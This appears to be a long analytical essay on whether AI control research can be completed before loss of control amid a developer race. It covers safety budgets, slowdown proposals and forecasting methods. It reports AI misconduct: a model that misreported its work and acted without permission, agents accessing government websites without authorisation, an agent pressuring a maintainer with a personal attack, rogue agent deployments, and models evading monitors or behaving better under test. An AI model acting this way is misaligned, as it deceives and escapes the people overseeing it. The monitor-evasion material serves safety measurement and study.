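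The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists 39 open roles in safety, policy and security at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind. Only some of these can be in control research. If Anthropic filled all 39 at a cost of $1 million each a year (an invented figure), it would spend $39 million a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the new staff would cost about 0.1% as much as the computing power and infrastructure. The comparison is unfair because it leaves out Anthropic's existing safety staff and the computing power that safety staff use, but it shows why counting jobs is a poor way to measure effort.

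Rapid growth can make true statements about safety spending misleading. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. If a tenth of it went to control research and the company doubled that amount every year, the share would fall to 5 per cent after one year and 2.5 per cent after two. Anthropic could truthfully say it had doubled its control research twice, although capability research had grown much faster.

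Published papers are no better as a measure. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide alignment research, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months previously. Better tools could account for part of the reduction, but automated tests do not give people more time to think about an unexpected result.

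We can't conclude from these figures alone that the effort is too small, because that depends on how much work remains and how soon it must be finished. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic is not clearly on track, its present effort is probably too small, unless extra people and computing power would not help. MIRI believes they would not help enough. If so, moving resources from capability to control would be useful mainly for slowing capability progress.

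### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Developers have also made their safety policies depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In April 2025 it added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

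That last condition should stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards rated eight out of ten and a reckless rival released a system with safeguards rated three, OpenAI could lower its own to just above three. The protection the rule gives would therefore depend on the least careful company able to build a high-risk system.

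A clause like this is evidence that OpenAI expected competitive pressure and wanted to be free to respond to it, but not that OpenAI has used that freedom. A reasonable argument for the clause is that one company's strict safeguards may prevent little harm if customers can get an equally dangerous system elsewhere. This argument is much stronger for misuse by customers than for loss of control, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would be no safer if somebody else had already built one.

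In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, but in August it announced a rewrite. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. According to The Next Web, in February 2026 the company abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy that had applied regardless of what other companies did.

### What the resignations show

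Coxon trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". In his account, Anthropic's staff believe that no rival would be as responsible, so the safest course is for Anthropic to win. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also reports his complaint that the two companies are more focused on beating each other. He called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, but he did not call it fake.

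He was probably sincere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so the protest cost him a lot of money. But he could still be wrong about some things. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so he was better placed to see the pressure to make models more capable than to judge the alignment research. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more critical than those who stay.

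Marks, who is still an employee, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The former employee and Russell also blame competition.

Other departures are weaker evidence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who used to lead safety teams. It does not explain why they left, and people leave for many reasons. When Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, for example, she noted that the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT that day.

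Developers compete for researchers as well as customers, and some researchers want more caution, so the possibility of further resignations may push companies towards safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August.

### Whether a chief executive can stop

Russell thinks that chief executives are caught in something like the prisoner's dilemma. In Gardels's essay, he imagines one who refuses to release another system until the control problem is solved. The company would go out of business, the investors would fire its leader, and "no good would come of it". *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell said in February that if one company disarmed alone, competitors would quickly take its place. The head of one AI company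 told him that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case.

Russell has talked to people who run AI companies, and most of his critics have not. But he did not name the executive, and anyone who runs an AI company has a reason to say they cannot stop, since it excuses them for carrying on. Investors might well fire a chief executive who stopped for decades, but they might not fire one who stopped for a month.

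OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a leading company can accept short delays without falling behind. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than four weeks later it began a phased release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company said the model surpassed Anthropic's best.

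Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after describing its pause. This may not have been the run it had put on hold, but it means a company can pause one part of its work and continue another.

### What the GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows

The best evidence against Russell's view came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, told him that it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking users for permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools when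 that might be unsafe.

Beaumont (2026) called the decision a delay in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model at all. Either way, OpenAI held back a more capable product in the middle of a race because the model failed alignment tests, which a company that did no work on control would not have run. Beaumont also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

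The decision is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its work or does things they didn't ask for, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix these faults. It also said it would turn to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. By early December, Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in its comparison. The shelving therefore seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years, and the extra work may well have produced a better-behaved model.

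Holding back a release does not necessarily postpone loss of control. If OpenAI uses the unreleased model in its own research, or trains the next one in the meantime, dangerous systems could arrive just as soon. A rule about internal use would help more. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. Holding back a release also adds nothing to long-term control research unless the company moves people or computing power to that research. OpenAI did at least put safety and alignment work first in August when it chose which paused projects to move to its new secure systems.

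In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. This is plausible after the events of August and September, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so, because a company that is preparing to sell shares would rather blame a late product on caution than on technical trouble. Someone would need to compare the planned and actual release dates, and the reasons for each delay, to find out how much the requirements have slowed releases.

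### What outside assessors can find out

Outside assessors could check some of these statements. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in an update on independent evaluators, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen the public institutions that support independent assessments.

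A company that intended to ignore control entirely would have little reason to give outsiders access. But a company could be open about its models while spending very little on controlling superintelligence. The assessors will help to test Russell's claim only if they can see how companies divide their staff and computing power, and can publish what they find. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic are a reason to doubt that they will be able to. Developers are likely to treat their use of computing power as confidential too, because disclosing it would help rivals judge how fast they are progressing.

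## Whether slowing the race would give control more time

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra showed that a leading company can accept a delay of weeks. People disagree about whether much longer delays would help. Some want AI development to stop until someone solves control. Anthropic says it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Paul Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Others want the United States to race because they fear Chinese superintelligence more than haste.

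### Stopping, slowing and securing

The best argument for stopping is that nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h is not enough, he writes: "You need to stop the car!" A slowdown adds a limited amount of time. If it turns three years into six but solving control takes ten years, the solution still comes four years late. A stop that lasts until somebody solves control avoids this problem, but governments would have to enforce it for that long, which MIRI thinks could be generations.

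Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that more time would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A company that paused alone would mainly change who was in front. Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if developers could verify that others at or near the frontier had slowed down. A joint slowdown would set each company back much less than stopping alone, because none would lose its place. But the most reluctant developer near the frontier could block the whole arrangement by refusing to take part.

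Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they have secured their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their techniques for building models, so that a later slowdown remains possible. He told Patel that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have serious drawbacks, partly because AI companies' security is too weak. If China had already stolen a model's weights or the techniques for building it, a developer that saw the model going wrong and waited would let China go ahead with the same system. It would be easier to test whether a company is secure than to agree that control had been solved, so this pause has a clearer end. But good security would not make a model easier to control.

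### The case for racing

Many people who favour racing accept that AGI is dangerous but worry more about who will control it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". According to an essay on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". The US government's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

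Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote all three, set out the reasoning. Whoever controls AGI could automate most work, pull far ahead in technology and turn that lead into military superiority. An authoritarian government might use this power to dominate the world permanently and abolish free elections everywhere. So if somebody is going to build AGI soon, a democracy should build it first. Also, only a country that is well ahead can stop to work on safety without losing the race.

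Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain so much. AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival whose AI is at level 15, but not a rival whose AI is at level 29. An intelligence explosion might create a large lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

They also argue that solving alignment would not remove the other dangers of a race. A country that expected to lose the race might start a war to stop its rival from winning. AI that could locate nuclear submarines would threaten a state's ability to retaliate after an attack, so nuclear powers might put their weapons on higher alert.

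The argument for racing is strongest if people are likely to keep control whoever wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the chance that the United States builds superintelligence first from 60 to 80 per cent, but also raises the chance of losing control of it, whoever builds it, from 20 to 50 per cent. The chance of superintelligence under American control then falls from 48 per cent (0.6 × 0.8) to 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). The chance of superintelligence under Chinese control also falls, from 32 to 10 per cent. Someone who considered Chinese control worse than no human control might still race, but someone who mainly wanted a democracy to be in charge would not.

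It is also not certain that China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in 2025 found no good evidence in China's public statements or investment that it was racing to AGI. They warn that American racing could create the rival it is meant to beat. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, but they think no country is in that situation. The 2025 evidence may be out of date, and the US government has since talked more openly about winning.

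### How companies and governments responded in 2026

As recently as January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them not to.

By early September, some industry leaders wanted to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

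On 12 September Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage, and that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits on the pace of progress among democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to halt training.

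His rivals agreed within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk, and *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Critics suspected Anthropic of self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit the leader, though companies trailing Anthropic supported the call too. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason not to let it write the rules, but it does not show that a slowdown would not help AI control.

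President Donald Trump rejected it the next day. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*) and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A day later he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

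Other governments also gave the proposed slowdown little support. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Trump and Chinese state media each thought a slowdown would benefit the other's country.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not require anyone to slow down, and Amodei, who signed it, described it as only "a start".

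On 30 November Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Reuters noted that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

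Häggström finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He optimistically assumes that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits, because Anthropic could continue its research with older models during each wait. Therefore, only the legal version could come close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

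In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites AI's benefits, the danger of authoritarian states building it first and his belief that people can build it safely. In July, according to Gardels, Russell had said that Amodei and Hassabis both wanted to stop if everyone else agreed to. Anthropic's June paper allows for a temporary pause on those terms, but in his own essays Amodei asks only for a slower pace.

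### When a slowdown widens the gap

A slowdown helps only if it slows capability more than it slows control. Suppose that capability runs at a fraction *f* of its present pace for *T* years, while control research runs at a fraction *g* of its own. Measured in years of work at the present pace, the time left falls by *fT* and the time needed falls by *gT*, so the gap grows by

(*g* − *f*) × *T*.

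If AI capabilities advance at half speed for two years while control research continues at full speed, control research gains a year relative to capabilities, but it gains no time if it also slows to half speed.

| Pace of control research | Change in the gap after a two-year full pause | Change in the gap after two years at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +2 years | +1 year |
| 50% | +1 year | None |
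| 25% | +6 months | −6 months |
| 0% | None | −1 year |

Slowing the race might also slow control research, because companies pay for it by selling new models, or because politicians and donors lose interest once the danger seems further away. A well-designed slowdown would protect control research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is short but well designed, because it keeps a new model out of capability research while letting alignment researchers use it.

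Christiano's pause would slow capability progress without stopping it. In Ajeya Cotra's simplest calculation, a doubling of overall progress means that better algorithms now contribute three times as much progress as more training compute. If that is right, pausing algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing would cut the pace to a quarter. If control research continued at full speed, it would gain nine months on capability for each year of the pause.

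### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei used to ask what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong.

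This is his reply to the objection that control research needs stronger models. The reply is reasonable, since researchers have not finished explaining why Mythos 5 attacked people it could identify as real. But it doesn't establish when to slow down, because researchers will probably learn even more from next year's models. The right time depends on whether the extra knowledge from a stronger model is worth the extra danger of building it. People who are unsure how close the danger is have reason to slow down before they have learned everything they can from current models.

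Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much of the work does not need stronger models. The United States and China, for example, would need time to negotiate an agreement that removes the loser's reason to start a war. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

### Accumulated computing power

Some of the progress that a pause postpones might arrive all at once when the pause ends. If chipmakers keep working through a two-year pause, developers will have far more computing power at the end of it than at the start. Suppose this lets them make a year's worth of progress almost immediately. The pause then gives control research one extra year rather than two. If control research also ran at half speed during the pause, it would lose a year's worth of work, which would cancel the gain.

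Developers could avoid the jump by agreeing to increase the size of their training runs gradually after the pause. They could also use the spare chips for control research during the pause, which would raise *g*. But improvements in chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of any given capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to train models more capable than today's best without large data centres. As the pause went on, more people would be able to break it, so it would become harder to maintain.

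### Less careful rivals and stolen weights

A developer that slows down alone can gain only about as much time as its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose it is three months ahead and halves its speed. The rival catches up after six months and then takes the lead, so the most capable AI in the world is three months behind where it would have been. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after three months, and the delay is the same.

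Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic cannot gain more than a few months by slowing down alone. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could gain as much time as their lead over China. The delay might be somewhat longer, because followers often learn from the leader. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rivals can train their models on a leading model's answers, which is easier than making the next advance themselves.

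Amodei and Anthropic's policy staff want the United States to protect its lead by keeping the most advanced chips from China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Chip controls would make an American slowdown safer if China refused to join it. But they might make China less likely to join, since its state media already describe the slowdown as containment.

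The lead is worth little if China can steal the model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the fifth of which would withstand the best-resourced state attackers. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and are very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. If so, Anthropic's six-week delay is far too short to secure its weights against a determined government, and Christiano's pause could last a long time unless AI helps companies improve their security quickly.

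The risk of model weights being stolen is at least as good an argument against racing. If a country races to a 12-month lead and a rival then steals the weights, the country no longer has a lead it could use for safety work, and the rival has a dangerous system too. So even people who disagree about how fast to develop AI should agree on better security.

### What inspectors could verify

A slowdown among rivals needs some way to catch cheating, because anyone who kept going in secret could take the lead. Anthropic's June paper says that several well-funded labs in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. Countries have done something similar for nuclear missiles, but building the inspection systems and the trust took decades. AI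 is harder to inspect because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose equipment.

Some of this is possible already. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. An evaluator at Anthropic could check whether staff kept a new model out of capability research for 14 days. If OpenAI gave evaluators the same access, each company could have some confidence that the other was keeping to a common pace. But an evaluator in San Francisco could not discover a secret training run in China.

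Inspectors could check a limit on the largest training runs more easily than Christiano's pause, at least while such runs need enormous data centres. The pause would be harder to check because researchers can test many new algorithms in small experiments that look like ordinary work. An agreement based on data centres would become less reliable as smaller data centres became sufficient, which is a reason to start early.

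Verification would not punish cheating, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong and apply even to small violations. They find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions. They discuss a plan by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states threaten to sabotage any project that tries to build superintelligence, with missile strikes as a last resort. This might delay dangerous systems for a while without requiring much trust between governments. But a state might attack a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training such a system there, and the conflict could become nuclear.

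### Waiting for a disaster

In Gardels's essay, Russell recounts that the unnamed chief executive expects governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, and calls this the best case. His worse case is that governments do nothing and a much larger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe follows later.

The events of 2026 partly support this view. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but Washington's main response to a run of safety failures was a voluntary accord. Amodei admitted that the attack was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Garekar (2026) also concluded in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before serious incidents occurred. But governments have taken small steps without a disaster. In September the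 White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

A disaster might not give people more time to solve control. They would have to survive it and still be able to stop the systems responsible, and governments would have to act before more capable systems arrived. If a disaster came a year before loss of control and governments took 18 months to respond, they would be six months too late. They might also respond by building stronger AI for their own defence, which would speed up the race. And if MIRI is right that a misaligned system would behave well until it could win, there may be no smaller disaster before control is lost.

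## How the gap could be measured

People may get no warning from a smaller disaster, so they need to estimate the gap in advance. They would define the end of each period, choose what to measure, turn the measurements into probabilities for different dates, work out how the two times affect each other, and calculate the chance that AI control is solved before control is lost.

### Defining the endpoints

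Researchers use "loss of control" for different kinds of events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts them into three degrees by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The attack on Hugging Face lasted only days, so it was not very persistent. Russell's claim is about the most persistent events, where people cannot interrupt the harm at all. A forecaster who counts milder events will give an earlier date, so two forecasters who expect the same things from AI can give different dates because they define the term differently.

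Forecasters also need an endpoint they can test for. Majumdar's analysis of AGI lists what to specify: the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success, and how much computing power, memory, time and outside help the system may use. "Human-level" is too vague because people differ so much in ability, education and tools. A better endpoint might be an AI system that, in at least half of realistic exercises, keeps copies of itself running for 90 days while its developer and a government try to shut them down. Experts could dispute the choice of 90 days, but it would give them a specific event to forecast.

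To estimate how long solving control will take, forecasters have to choose a standard of success, from good behaviour in tests to mathematical proof, and an acceptable level of risk. They also have to decide whether the period ends when somebody finds a method or when every leading developer uses it. If adoption takes two years, ending the period at discovery makes the gap look two years better than it is. Separate estimates for current and full effort would also help.

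### From capability scores to dates

Usable measures of capability already exist, such as the length of task an AI system can complete and the rate at which benchmark scores rise. Suppose the best systems can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and this length doubles every four months. If loss of control requires systems that can do 1,600-hour tasks, the length has to grow a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months. The table varies both assumptions.

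| Task length needed for loss of control | Time left if length doubles every 4 months | Time left if length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 13 months | 23 months |
| 1,600 hours | 27 months | 47 months |
| 16,000 hours | 40 months | 70 months |

A forecaster can give each of the six results a probability to get a rough distribution of dates. Here the date depends less on the doubling time than on the task length needed, which nobody has measured.

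Evaluators can also study abilities more closely related to loss of control. In its 2025 *AI Action Plan comment* to the US government, METR singled out long-term autonomy, automated AI research and the ability to subvert human control. It also recommended measuring how far leading developers have automated their research.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. In its June *Progress Report* (2026), METR summarised its finding that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

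A rogue deployment is still far from loss of control if people can find the agents and shut them down. Evaluators could repeatedly estimate how long such a deployment would survive a determined search. If the estimate rose from hours to weeks, that would be better evidence about how much time is left before control is lost than a higher score on a coding test.

### Measuring progress on control

Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they have not settled how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over. But researchers could use several partial measures.

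One measure of the gap is how often models misbehave in tests. A newer model may misbehave less because its developer has better methods of preventing it, or more because it is clever enough to find new ways to cheat. Comparing models of equal capability separates these effects. Suppose this year's best model scores 150 on a capability index and misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs, while a cheaper model next year also scores 150 but misbehaves in only 2 per cent. The methods have then improved for models at that level of capability. If next year's best model scores 170 and still misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs, the improvement has only kept up with capability.

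Very low rates of misbehaviour are hard to establish. If a model never misbehaves in 100 runs, its true rate could still be about 3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Averages can also hide the worst failures, so Majumdar distinguishes average performance from the level a system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. A model that scores 95 per cent for good behaviour on every task has the same average as one that behaves perfectly on 95 per cent of tasks and disastrously on the rest.

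Misbehaviour rates are also misleading when models recognise a test and behave better. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR suggests several remedies, including highly realistic simulations, though it is unsure whether they are feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect when a model is thinking about being tested, and may look at how companies could track misbehaviour in real use.

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests but are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into accepting it. To calculate how often agents do this, we would need to know how many others had their code rejected and did not attack the maintainer.

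Researchers can also estimate how much sabotage monitors miss by planting some themselves. Suppose they hide 100 acts of sabotage in the work of AI agents, and the monitors catch 90 of them, along with 18 real acts. If real sabotage is as easy to catch as planted sabotage, those 18 are about 90 per cent of the real acts, so there were about 20 and the monitors missed two. But if the monitors catch only 30 per cent of real sabotage, there were 60 real acts and they missed 42. The method works only if researchers can plant sabotage as subtle as what AI systems would produce, which gets harder as the systems become more capable.

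METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes similar experiments. In one, a model solved a difficult science problem while trying to convince an automated monitor that it was working in a different field. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning were highly effective when the problem required reasoning, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for fooling them. Models that could do longer tasks were better at both monitoring and evading monitors.

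METR hopes to find out how much weaker a monitor can safely be than the model it watches. That gap could serve roughly as a unit of progress on control. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of planted sabotage by models one generation ahead of it, and a year later a monitor can do the same with models two generations ahead, overseers have gained one generation. The measure would still miss dangers that do not involve sabotage, such as a mistake that the monitor also makes.

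Researchers can also test monitors by attacking them. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found others at Anthropic in March. Such exercises reveal weaknesses that a fixed set of planted faults might miss, but the number of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret, because finding fewer next time could mean better monitoring or less skilled testers.

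Another approach is to check whether researchers reach milestones on schedule. If they plan to reach four milestones in four years but have reached only two after three years, they are taking one and a half times as long as planned, and at that rate all four will take six years. OpenAI's four-year deadline for Superalignment could have served as such a milestone if the company had kept the team. The main weakness of this approach is that nobody has a complete list of milestones, so researchers could reach every one on their list on schedule and then discover that they had left out the hardest problem.

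The share of research effort given to control is easier to express as a number. It would also show one effect of a race, since it would fall if developers moved computing power and staff from control to capability research. But a company could double the share without getting closer to a solution if the extra work made no progress on the hardest problem. It could also raise the share by relabeling ordinary product testing as control research. As AI agents do more of the research, staff numbers become less informative, so outsiders would need to know how much computing power the agents use for each kind of work.

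None of these measures gives a date, so forecasters would have to show experts the latest results and ask when they expect researchers to reach the chosen standard. They could also ask about nearer events, such as whether monitors will catch 95 per cent of planted sabotage by the end of next year. Experts who did well on these questions would deserve more weight, although predicting one year ahead accurately does not guarantee accuracy over 20 years.

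### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the median time to loss of control is 3 years and the median time to solve control is 8 years. A lognormal distribution suits such times because they cannot be negative but can be very long. In this distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so the time is as likely to be less than half the median as more than twice the median.

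The log standard deviation measures how wide the bell curve is. If it is 0.8 for loss of control and 1.0 for solving control, there is about a two in three chance that loss of control is between 1.3 and 6.7 years away, and the same chance that solving control takes between 2.9 and 22 years.

Let *L* be the time to loss of control and *S* the time to solve control. Control comes first if ln *L* − ln *S* is greater than zero. If the two times are independent, this difference also follows a bell curve, and the calculation has four steps:

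1. The middle of the curve is ln 3 − ln 8 = −0.98.
2. Its standard deviation is √(0.8² + 1.0²) = √1.64 = 1.28.
3. Zero is therefore 0.98/1.28 = 0.77 standard deviations above the middle.
4. About 22 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point, so control has about a 22 per cent chance of coming first.

The two times are probably not independent. If AI automates research, both may be short, and if AI progress stalls, both may be long. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the standard deviation in the second step becomes √(1.64 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0) = √0.84 = 0.92. Zero is then 1.07 standard deviations above the middle, and the chance that control comes first falls to about 14 per cent. In this example, control comes first only if loss of control is unusually late or the solution is unusually early. The correlation makes that less likely to be enough, because a late loss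 of control tends to come with a late solution.

Automated research could still be beneficial, because it might greatly shorten the median time to solve control, while the correlation leaves both medians unchanged. A race could push the correlation the other way. Forecasters who are unsure how intense the race will be should expect a shorter time to loss of control to go with a longer time to solve control.

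If the times are independent again, but a race moves the medians to 2 and 10 years, the middle of the curve is ln 2 − ln 10 = −1.61. Zero is therefore 1.61/1.28 = 1.26 standard deviations above the middle, and the chance that control comes first is about 10 per cent.

| Assumption | Median time to loss of control (years) | Median time to solve control (years) | Correlation | Chance that control comes first |
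|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 8 | 0 | 22% |
| Both times tend to be short or long together | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 14% |
| One tends to be short when the other is long | 3 | 8 | −0.5 | 27% |
| Race only speeds up capability | 2 | 8 | 0 | 14% |
| Race only slows control research | 3 | 10 | 0 | 17% |
| Race does both | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Full effort halves the time to solve control | 3 | 4 | 0 | 41% |

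In this example, cutting the median time until loss of control from three years to two does more damage than raising the median time for the control work from eight years to ten. The calculation depends on the ratio between the medians, and the first change is a cut of a third while the second is an increase of only a quarter.

Better measurement could lower the estimated chance of solving control in time. If researchers reduced the log standard deviation of the time needed to solve control from 1.0 to 0.5 and the median stayed at eight years, the chance in the starting case would fall from 22 to 15 per cent. They would be more confident that solving control takes about eight years, so a very quick solution would seem less likely.

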